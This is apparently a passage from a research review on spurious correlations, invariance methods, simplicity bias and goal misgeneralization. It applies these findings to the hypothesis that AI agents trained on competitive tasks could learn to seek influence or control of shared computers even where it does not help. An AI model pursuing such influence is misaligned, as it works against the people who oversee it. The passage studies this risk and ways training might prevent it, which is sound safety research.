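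The answer changes if the data depend on the dial analytically, which means roughly that behaviour over any small range determines behaviour everywhere, as it does for a polynomial. For finite sets of inputs and labels, a relation that varies anywhere in such a family differs between almost any two settings, so almost any two settings are enough to identify the relations that hold across the whole family. But the guarantee covers only what the dial controls. In the altered regression, the dial sets the heating, and the misleading rule is invariant at every setting. The rule fails when somebody disconnects the thermometer, which the dial does not control.

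Kamath and colleagues found a separate weakness in IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. In a simplified form of the coloured-digit task, the digit disagreed with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagreed 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. Some rules that use colour also pass IRMv1's check on the scale of the predictions. The rule that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty grows had a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a predictor using only the digit. Adding more training environments would not change that rule if the colour disagreed less than 28% of the time in each. With actual neural networks, though, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

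A related failure shows that what a method compares matters as much as how varied the data are. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a method that rewards representations for keeping classes compact and well separated. They also required one coding operator to be optimal in every training environment. A representation built entirely on an unstable feature met this requirement exactly, even though the feature's reliability could differ between environments and a perfectly stable feature was available.

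### Diversity counts for more than number

The theorems so far count environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* also measures how far apart they are, with a separation parameter $\gamma$. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest difference between any two environments in the average of any one misleading feature. Provided that every misleading direction varies enough, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

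$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions, $d$ the total number and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each one, but doubling the separation cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be worth more than many similar ones. The proviso brings back the earlier count, since the paper's sufficient condition for exposing all $d-k$ misleading directions needs at least $d-k+1$ environments.

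In simulations, the learner identified 20% of the invariant features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was raised to 0.6. Zhou and colleagues also compared two levels of diversity on image tasks with known shortcuts. For the coloured digits, they varied how much the reliability of colour differed between training environments. For CelebA (hair colour in portraits, with sex as the shortcut) and Waterbirds (bird type, with background as the shortcut), they used a cruder substitute, reducing the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to zero. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst.

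| Dataset | Ordinary training, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | Ordinary training, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

In every row, ordinary training on the more varied data beat IRM on the less varied data. This is partly because, without a shared bias, the shortcut no longer helps ordinary training on average. IRM's seven-point lead on the coloured digits at low diversity is odd, because $\gamma$ was zero there and the environments had no difference in colour for IRM to detect. That lead must come from some other effect of the penalty.

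Varied training environments may still not be enough for an efficient algorithm to find the invariant feature. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that searches exhaustively can identify it from a polynomial number of examples. Any efficient method that did the same would also solve a search problem that they assume to be hard. This is a worst-case result. In their simulations, exhaustive search reached the same accuracy as the best efficient method with up to 27 times fewer examples.

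### DomainBed

Most of the theory above concerns small linear models. For photographs and drawings, the standard test has been DomainBed, introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They built it because researchers had been comparing methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. The first release had nine training methods and seven collections of images. One collection, PACS, contains the same seven kinds of object in four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). Each test trains a model on all the domains but one and measures its accuracy on the one left out. The full comparison required training 45,900 networks.

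Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best of the nine methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that their ERM results beat the previously published averages for specialized methods on four of the datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

IRM's score on the coloured digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. When they used held-out data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM could learn to ignore colour, but the researchers could not tell from the training domains which settings would make it do so.

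The averages make the comparison look more informative about invariance than it is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that, outside the coloured digits, changing the domain changes how images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. A sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". This is surface variety in the terms used here, so a method that looks for unstable relations has little to find.

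Later work has mostly raised the scores by other means. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining many trained models beats ERM on these benchmarks, but all of them have to be trained. Starting from a better model helps even more. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training on pooled data, with a linear layer on top of a large pretrained image model, reached 98.6% on PACS, compared with 85.7% for ERM in the 2020 study. Giving the classifier information about the domain added 0.4 points with a small version of that model and nothing with the large one.

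*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) introduces an invariance method that beat its competitors on three of the collections when the pretrained network was frozen. In one PACS test where the whole network was trained, the method lost this advantage, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM.

Adding domains does not always help either. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) increased the number of training domains while holding the training budget fixed, and accuracy rose and then fell. They argue that a strict invariance requirement keeps only features that are stable in every domain, so each new domain can eliminate a useful feature that is stable in most of the others. Their method requires stability only within groups of domains.

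### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A classifier that relies on a constant but misleading feature gives wrong labels, but an agent that relies on one may keep all its skills and use them to reach the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with an agent that stops doing anything sensible in new conditions.

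Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still crossed the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

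The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have. But reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had mostly learned to reach the end. *Invariance Pair Guidance*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, uses the term "perfect spurious correlation" for this extreme case, in which some combinations of feature and label never occur in training.

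Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was pursuing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. One training run had therefore taught the part that chooses actions to move right and the critic to value a place near the wall, both as substitutes for the coin.

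In one maze experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another, the reward during training was a yellow line in a random place. When the agent was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned colour more than shape. Both features predicted the reward equally well in training, so the training data could not have determined which one the agent favoured. The next section discusses why a learner favours one of two equally good features.

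The keys-and-chests experiment comes closest to the argument about influence. The agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. Each chest opened uses up one key and earns a reward, but keys earn nothing in themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always scarce and almost always worth collecting. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its return, since later rewards count for less. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

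The agent kept pursuing a resource that had only been a means to reward, even when the resource no longer helped. Scarcity was constant in training, and the agent continued the behaviour suited to it after the scarcity ended. Similarly, an AI system trained only on tasks with rivals for a scarce resource could learn to seek influence even when influence doesn't help.

How much this supports premise 4, that a learner encodes a constant structure as a goal, depends on what "goal" means. Langosco and colleagues say a policy has a goal if it behaves more like an agent maximizing some reward than like a fixed mechanism. They could calculate this only in a small grid world, where a policy that went to its target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent by this measure. The test would not distinguish an agent that predicts outcomes from one with a well-practised habit of turning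 towards keys. The networks were also small, and each was trained on one game, with no knowledge of the world beyond it.

### Why moving a few coins worked

The most useful result for prevention also comes from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels made the agents run past the coin far less often, and randomizing more helped further. Training on thousands of different layouts had not had this effect, because the coin was at the end of every one.

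It's surprising that moving the coin in only 2% of levels was enough, because a similar change to the altered regression would hardly affect ordinary training. Disconnecting the thermometer in 2% of the first building's data would lower its weight only from 0.909 to 0.893. The likely explanation is that going to the coin earns the full reward in every level, so it is never worse than running right and is sometimes better. The heater, however, is a worse guide than the thermometer in 98% of the data, so ordinary training still puts a large weight on the thermometer, even though this occasionally produces a large error.

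The maze experiment shows that small changes aren't always enough, even for agents. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner, the agents kept using the corner as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. An agent that goes to the corner first can still easily find cheese a few steps away, so the mistaken policy lost little reward.

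Researchers can also create the missing variation artificially. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a system that locates the animal in each training photograph, cuts it out and has an image generator paint four new backgrounds around it. The label stays the same, so the background is no longer linked to it. Like moving the coin, this requires somebody to already suspect that the background is misleading.

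### What this means for competition

If gaining ground on rivals raises the reward in the same way in law, chemistry and logistics tasks, the argument about influence is right that the surface variety of these tasks offers no protection.

The same mathematics suggests varying the structure itself as a remedy. The CoinRun result suggests that a fairly small number of tasks might be enough, but only under conditions that are easy to miss.

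Removing rival agents from some training tasks might achieve very little. Suppose an agent has learned to hoard computing time because other agents used to take it. In a task with no other agents and plenty of computing time, hoarding may not reduce the agent's reward, so training would not correct it. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that ran past the coin lost the whole reward. To correct influence-seeking in the same way, training would need tasks in which an agent does worse by seeking influence, perhaps because sharing a resource finishes the job sooner.

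Moving a few coins worked partly because the intended behaviour did as well as the mistaken one everywhere else. If seeking influence brings extra reward in most tasks, a few exceptions will not train the agent to stop seeking it in the rest. An agent that can tell whether it has rivals may learn to seek influence only when it does. This would be safer than always seeking it, since the behaviour would stop when the competition did, but the agent would still seek influence wherever it believed it had rivals.

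Competition may also coincide with other features of the training tasks. Rosenfeld and colleagues' result implies that misleading features have to vary separately, because a combination of them can stay constant while each one changes. Suppose a program scores every task with rivals and a human judges every task without them. An agent that seeks influence only in the first group might be responding to the rivals or to the scoring program, and its training record would fit both explanations. Telling them apart would take tasks with rivals and a human judge, or tasks without rivals that a program scores.

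## What ordinary training encodes when tasks vary

On the coloured digits, ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour because colour predicted the label better than the digit did. Influence, unlike the digit, might predict reward as well as any other feature if it increases reward in every task, and gradient descent could then learn it without an invariance penalty. But within any one task, a feature that is useful only there may predict reward equally well. A small model shows what ordinary training learns when two features are equally predictive.

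### Fifty tasks and one shared feature

Suppose a model learns $K$ tasks, and the right output in each of them is 1. Every task has a private feature, which is 1 in that task and 0 in all the others. There is also a shared feature, which has the same value $s$ in every task. In task $k$ the model outputs

$$\hat y_k = s\,w_0 + w_k$$

where $w_0$ is the weight on the shared feature and $w_k$ the weight on the private one. The model could fit the data perfectly by putting everything on the shared feature, or by ignoring it and learning $K$ separate rules. The data don't favour either solution.

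Gradient descent that starts with all the weights at zero ends up with a particular mixture. For squared error, each step moves $w_k$ in proportion to the error in task $k$, and moves $w_0$ in proportion to $s$ times the sum of the errors in all the tasks. The errors are equal, so $w_0$ is always $Ks$ times as large as each private weight. When the error reaches zero, the shared feature carries this much of the output:

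$$s\,w_0 = \frac{Ks^2}{1+Ks^2}$$

With $s = 1$, that is 50% for one task and 98% for fifty. All fifty tasks push the shared weight in the same direction, while only one task pushes each private weight. In a new, fifty-first task, whose private feature still has a weight of zero, the model outputs 0.98 straight away.

This result seems to support premise 1, that training in many environments encodes what stays constant, but it depends heavily on $s$, the strength with which the shared feature appears in the input. With $s = 0.1$, the shared feature contributes only a third of the output after fifty tasks. The shared weight still grows five times as fast as each private weight, but only a tenth of it reaches the output, so the private features remove most of the error. The shared feature would need 100 tasks to contribute half of the output and 900 to contribute 90%.

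Even when the model relies mainly on the shared feature, it has learned only an intercept, a constant added to every output, because the feature never changes. If an output of 1 stood for "take control of the shared computer", the model would take control in every new task, whether or not that was useful. This is a default, like Ada's habit of turning off the lights, rather than a goal, because the toy model can't predict what its actions lead to.

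### Training on one environment at a time

The private features in the toy model are harmless outside their own tasks, but real features can help in one task and mislead in another. Whether a learner keeps such features depends partly on how training groups the data into batches (the examples used for each update). *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) shows that ordinary gradient descent can discard them on its own if each batch comes from a single environment.

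They study a problem called matrix sensing, in which the target in environment $e$ is

$$y = \langle X, A^\star\rangle + \langle X, A^{(e)}\rangle$$

$X$ is a square table of random inputs, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The matrix $A^\star$ is the invariant signal, and $A^{(e)}$ is a spurious signal that changes with the environment. The spurious signal doesn't average to zero, so the most accurate rule for the pooled data includes it.

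The learner fits a matrix of the form $UU^\top$, starting from a very small $U$. Because $U$ is multiplied by its transpose, each update rescales what the model has learned instead of adding a fixed amount. In a simple case, there is one invariant component, whose true strength is 1, and one spurious component, whose strength $\sigma_e$ depends on the environment. While both are small in the model, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the invariant component by roughly $1+\eta$ and the spurious one by roughly $1+\eta\sigma_e$.

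Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_e$ alternates between 9 and −7, averaging 1. The spurious component then grows by 45% in one step and shrinks by 35% in the next, which leaves it about 6% smaller after each pair of steps. After 100 steps it has about 5% of its original size, while the invariant component has grown more than 130-fold. If every batch instead mixes the two environments equally, each update depends only on the average strength of 1, so both components grow by 5% per step and the model learns both.

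The steps have to be large. With $\eta = 0.01$, the spurious component grows by 9% and shrinks by 7%, so it grows overall and the model starts to learn it.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With spurious strengths of $1+M$ and $1-M$ and a step size of 0.05, the model stopped learning the spurious signal once $M$ reached about 5. They also prove that training on pooled batches leads to a mixture of the invariant and spurious signals, even with early stopping.

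The theorem requires that the invariant and spurious signals each involve only a few directions, and that these be nearly at right angles. Its constants also allow no step size unless the spurious signal is more than 1,500 times as strong as the invariant one in some environment. The simulations worked with far smaller differences, so the constants are probably much stricter than necessary. The result extends to a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. Xu and colleagues suggest that the result partly explains why special invariance methods may be unnecessary in practice, but their experiments don't include the deep networks that people use.

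The theorem also assumes that the weights start tiny, so it doesn't cover a language model that already has a feature from earlier training and is now learning new tasks.

A further limit, more important for influence, is that a component shrinks only if its strength is negative in some environments. If $\sigma_e$ alternated between 0.5 and 1.5, every step would enlarge the component. So training on one task at a time can remove a habit that helps in some tasks and hurts in others, but it won't remove one that always helps, however much the benefit varies. If influence helps in every task, this kind of training would make it stand out more.

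The environments also have to differ in the right respect, and the two buildings with different heating did not. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, give the example of bird photographs from Portugal and Spain, which may show the same species in the same surroundings. If they do, separating the photographs into batches by country would not help.

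### Easy features crowd out hard ones

In the toy model, a low $s$ put the shared feature at a disadvantage. Features in real data can also be hard to use because of their shape. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this difficulty by counting how many straight cuts a classifier needs to separate two classes using one feature. For their simplest feature, the positive examples lie on one side and the negative ones on the other, so one cut is enough. For a harder one, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the classifier needs four cuts.

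One experiment trained networks on data with one simple feature and up to 249 harder five-band features. Any one of these features was enough to predict the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' ability to separate the classes to chance, while scrambling all 249 harder features had no effect on it. The networks could learn the harder features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was missing.

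The preference persisted when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while every hard feature (now with seven bands) was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. An extensive search over training settings found none that fixed this.

The result was similar for images. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photographs.

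Part of the explanation is an effect called gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analyse it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Write the label as $y = \pm 1$ and the network's score as $f$, where a positive score is a vote for $+1$. The loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and the example's contribution to the next update is proportional to

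$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

When $yf$ is 0, this factor is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised $yf$ to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example then has almost no effect on training, so other features in it that could predict the label get very little reinforcement.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate this with points on a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When they moved the classes just far enough apart to leave a narrow gap, the network separated them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. A penalty on large scores restored the curve, but longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) did not. Their theory covers two features in a simplified, linearized network, though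 they report the effect in practical settings too.

Gradient starvation can help or harm a feature that many tasks share. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced the term, describes how the most frequent features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. A feature that appears in every task is as frequent as possible, so it may prevent the network from learning features that are private to one task. But if each task has a private feature that is much easier to learn, the private features may reduce the loss so quickly that the network never learns the shared one.

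### How much accuracy a network gives up for ease

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured the trade-off between how easy a feature is to extract and how reliably it predicts the label. They gave a five-layer network strings of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract. The second half contained a hard feature that depended on a combination of digits, so no single digit predicted it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

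The feature a network would favour was often predictable before training. In image experiments where two properties both predicted the label perfectly, networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A simple classifier reading the internal activity of an untrained network also decoded colour most easily, then shape, then texture.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input), which earlier work had tended to mix. They built datasets with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less reliable but larger in scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied more on the shortcut. In one test, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times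 as large as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable.

Linear models showed little of this bias, while a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The toy model is also linear, but it is very sensitive to the strength of the shared feature because many weightings fit its data perfectly, and the result depends on the path that training takes. The noisy data in the 2023 experiments had one best linear weighting, which a linear model can reach whatever the scale of the features. Nonlinear networks departed from the best rule even though the data identified it.

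In theory, more data can overcome the preference for easy features. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys both a rule and corrections to its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives a shorter total message after roughly 3,100 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, they found that networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

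Their account implies that a learner never switches to the complex rule if the shortcut predicts equally well, because switching would save no corrections. It also suggests that shared rules have an advantage when there are many tasks. Fifty private rules of 100 bits each would take 5,000 bits, while one shared rule might take 1,000. With those sizes, an ideal compressor would use the shared rule once there were more than ten tasks, even though it is ten times as complex as each private rule. But gradient descent doesn't always find the shortest description. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks kept relying on the 95% feature even though they had enough data to learn a perfect one.

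### Language models and newer optimizers

Language models also learn easy patterns first. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models change during training, reviews evidence that a language model's early predictions follow how common each word is, and that a part of the network specialized in pairs of neighbouring words forms early. It adds that models may also prefer simple patterns because training favours frequent patterns, and simple ones are frequent in natural data. If so, training could favour a complex feature that enough tasks shared.

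*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) extends the theory of simplicity bias to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A model can often predict the next word in several ways, such as from a memorized phrase, a sentence template, the style or the topic, so a low loss may mean only that it has found the easiest one. The paper proposes training a small model briefly to see which examples it learns quickly. Developers would then repeat or rephrase the other examples in the main model's training data so the main model learns easy and hard features at a more even pace.

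The optimizer also affects which features a model learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of gradient descent on small batches, with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more similar speeds. The models had to recognize digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. SGD concentrated on the dominant feature, so it did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but worse when the pixel was bright. Switching to Muon might therefore help a model learn a weak shared feature, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

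### Encoding a feature without relying on it

A network can contain information that has little or no effect on its output. Suppose the last hidden layer of a bird classifier contains one number for the bird's shape and another for the background, and the output layer gives shape a weight of 0.1 and background a weight of 2. The network encodes both features but relies almost entirely on the background.

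Retraining only the output layer would reveal this. The new weights can't create a feature that the earlier layers don't compute, so if the network becomes reliable on unusual backgrounds, those layers must already have encoded shape. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) states the general result in its title. In the earlier experiments on biographies and film reviews, IRM could shift a classifier away from a shortcut while DistilBERT's weights stayed fixed, so DistilBERT must also have already encoded something more useful than the shortcut.

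However, networks don't retain every feature they leave unused. Hermann and Lampinen trained small classifiers, often called probes, to read features from the internal activity of their networks. In the image experiments, probes could still detect task-irrelevant properties, but less accurately than in an untrained network. Accuracy sometimes fell below the untrained level even for a property that predicted the label perfectly, because the network had learned to use a different one.

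The hard feature in the binary strings was more difficult to decode. Probes could read it reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes hardly did better. Yet probes could recover single digits of the input with about 80% accuracy even when those digits were useless for the task. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined it.

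The same could be true of an AI agent and influence. An agent might encode which other agents are present, who controls the computers and how much time is left, without combining these facts into a general idea of influence. Another agent might have the general idea but not act on it. A probe that detected rivals would not distinguish between these two agents. Good behaviour wouldn't show that the idea was absent, and further training might need to change only a few weights for the agent to start using it.

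### When the shared feature sometimes misleads

Few features help in every task. The toy model can allow for this with one change. Let the shared feature be $+s$ in a proportion $q$ of the tasks and $-s$ in the rest, while the right output is still 1 everywhere. In the tasks where the feature points the right way, gradient descent from zero now gives it this much of the output:

$$(2q-1)\,\frac{Ks^2}{1+Ks^2}$$

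In the other tasks it pushes the output down by the same amount, and the private features make up the difference.

| Tasks and strength of the shared feature | Right way in all tasks | In 90% | In 75% | In 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, $s = 1$ | 98% | 78% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 tasks, $s = 0.1$ | 33% | 27% | 17% | 0% |
| 1,000 tasks, $s = 0.1$ | 91% | 73% | 45% | 0% |

Having many tasks can make up for a weak feature but not for an unreliable one, because the factor $2q-1$ does not depend on the number of tasks.

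*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) arrives at the same factor for a single task with two competing features. A core feature of strength $\beta_c$ always matches the label, and a spurious one of strength $\beta_s$ matches it with probability $\alpha$. The spurious feature wins when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

The two sides are proportional to the first steps that gradient descent takes on the two weights, starting from zero. A spurious feature that is right 90% of the time therefore has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature for its weight to grow more in the first step. In real networks, strength and reliability are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label increased.

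The argument about influence is strongest when it relies on frequency, which is also the basis for the claim that training reinforces widely useful motives more than narrow ones. If influence is rewarded in every task, $q$ is 1 and each new task reinforces it further.

Influence also has to predict reward beyond what the agent's other behaviour already explains. An agent that gets full marks in a coding task by writing correct code gains nothing from also controlling the server, so no update favours taking control. If some tasks penalize influence, how developers mix tasks into batches could matter. In pooled batches, the penalties offset only part of the gains from other tasks. If Xu and colleagues' result carries over to large networks, training with separate batches and large steps could remove the tendency to seek influence altogether, provided the penalties were severe enough.

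Ease of extraction is the most uncertain factor. Influence looks different in a negotiation, a trading game and a shared computing cluster, and the common element is much harder to detect than a phrase or a move that works in one of them. A small network trained from scratch might well learn fifty local habits instead of the shared feature. A language model has already learned from much human writing about power and rank, so it probably starts with features for both. If it prefers features that are easy to read before training, as Hermann and Lampinen's image networks did, influence could be one of the easier things for it to learn.

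## What evolution fixes in advance and what it leaves to learning

A newly hatched chick that has never seen a face will approach a pattern of two eye-like spots above a mouth-like one. But it has to learn what its mother looks like. It attaches itself to the first conspicuous object it meets, which in nature is usually the hen, and learns that object's appearance. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, describe a theory with two systems, one that specifies in advance what social partners generally look like and one that learns to recognize individuals. This division makes sense because faces have had the same layout for many generations, while each hen looks a little different.

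Biologists expect similar divisions elsewhere. If one response has been best for many generations, selection can build it in, which spares the animal the time and mistakes of learning. If the best response changes between generations but stays the same within a lifetime, it is worth learning. Premise 2 of the argument about influence, that humans came to seek status because competition stayed constant while habitats varied, relies on the first half of this principle. Experiments and models support the principle, but in some of them animals learn about conditions that stay constant or evolve a fixed response to conditions that change.

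### Two kinds of predictability

The ecologist David Stephens formalized the principle in 1991 by separating two kinds of predictability. Predictability between generations is how well parents' conditions indicate those their offspring will face, and predictability within a generation is how well an individual's early experience indicates what will happen later in its life. Bergman and Feldman's *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994) summarizes the conclusion that learning is advantageous for dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

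A stripped-down case shows how the two interact. Suppose an animal has to choose between two places to lay its eggs, A and B. A is the better place in a share $F$ of generations, so an animal that always picks A is right with probability $F$. Before choosing, the animal has one experience of the two places, and this points to the better one with probability $R$. An animal that follows its experience is therefore right with probability $R$. If both numbers are at least one half and learning costs nothing, following experience pays when

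$$R > F$$

If A is better in 90% of generations and experience is right 70% of the time, the animal should ignore its experience. Even a perfect reasoner would do so. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of A, and one experience that points to B only lowers them to about 4 to 1. The animal would need three independent experiences in a row that point to B before B became more likely to be better.

When conditions change so fast that experience predicts them no better than chance, learning is useless, however much conditions differ between generations. Selection may then act on other traits. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* reports that predictable fluctuations led fruit flies to evolve better survival at high temperatures, while unpredictable fluctuations favoured changes in how the flies reproduced.

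These ideas are hard to test in wild animals. Comparing species requires assumptions about their evolutionary past that often can't be checked, and the definition of "change" varies between models (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019, *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*). With fruit flies, researchers can set the evolutionary history themselves, as Dunlap and Stephens (2009) did in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Dunlap's dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes an experiment that varied both how often the best action stayed the same and how reliable experience was. Over 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether learning or an unlearned response evolved, as the theory predicts.

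"Stable across generations" is a matter of degree, because selection can keep up with slow change. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each with a ten-node neural network that judged food by a cue such as colour. The animals inherited their networks with occasional mutations. They could spend part of their lives adjusting four of the connections by trial and error, but this left less time to eat. The cue that marked the best food shifted at intervals.

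When the best cue shifted a lot every generation, the animals evolved to spend about 17 of their 500 time steps learning. When it shifted slightly every 100 generations, the ability to learn usually disappeared, because animals without it chose food practically as well as learners and had more time to eat. The cue still moved hundreds of times over the simulation, but mutation and selection could keep up.

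### Evolving a readiness to learn

Selection can also make some associations easier to learn than others, which is less specific than building in a response. Rats that feel sick after eating quickly learn to avoid a new flavour but are slow to connect the sickness with a new sound or light. With electric shocks, the pattern is reversed. Psychologists call this prepared learning. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, point out that in nature a taste is far more likely than a light to be related to the cause of an illness. Rats can also connect a taste with sickness that comes hours later, whereas most associations require events to be seconds or minutes apart.

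This explanation is plausible, but someone could invent a similar one for almost any pattern of learning. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that earlier explanations of prepared learning had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested the explanation by evolving prepared learning in fruit flies. The flies could use colours and smells to avoid a place with an unpleasant taste, and the experimenters controlled how reliable each kind of cue was. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a post on a biology blog, describes four experimental worlds, one for each combination of reliable and unreliable colours and smells, with ten fly populations in each. After 40 generations, flies from worlds where only one kind of cue was reliable learned better about that kind than about the other.

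These flies had evolved to learn more readily from one of their senses, because that sense had been reliable throughout the population's history. They had not simply evolved an aversion to one smell, since each fly still had to learn which smell to avoid.

The claim that evolution encodes what stays constant can mean that animals inherit a response, or that they inherit a bias in what they learn. An inherited learning bias leads to different behaviour in animals that grow up in different conditions. If people have inherited a similar bias about status, it might be a readiness to notice what earns respect in their own group.

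### Learning about something that never changes

By the simple rule above, experience doesn't help an animal if the same choice is right in every generation. Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested this in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, using flies that could lay their eggs on an orange or a pineapple jelly. The researchers always bred the next generation from eggs on the orange jelly in some populations and from eggs on the pineapple jelly in others, so the right choice never changed within a population.

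Half of these populations also had a chance to learn which jelly was right. For the first three hours, the wrong jelly contained quinine, which flies find very bitter. The jelly contained no quinine for the next six hours, and the experimenters normally bred only from eggs laid in the last three of those hours. Flies that remembered the bitter taste were more likely to lay on the right jelly, but so were flies that had inherited a preference for it.

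The original flies showed no detectable ability to learn from this treatment. By generation 46, the populations exposed to quinine had evolved this ability, even though the same choice was right every time. The populations not exposed to quinine and the control populations still showed none.

This seems to be because the inherited preference never became strong enough to make learning redundant. At the start, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. After 46 generations of breeding for pineapple with an opportunity to learn, flies that had not recently tasted quinine still laid only 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple. A fly that could also learn had an advantage over one that relied on this weak preference alone. Mery and Kawecki had based their prediction on an earlier model in which learning helps until the inherited preference is perfect. But progress had slowed so much in the real flies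 that their preference might never have become perfect.

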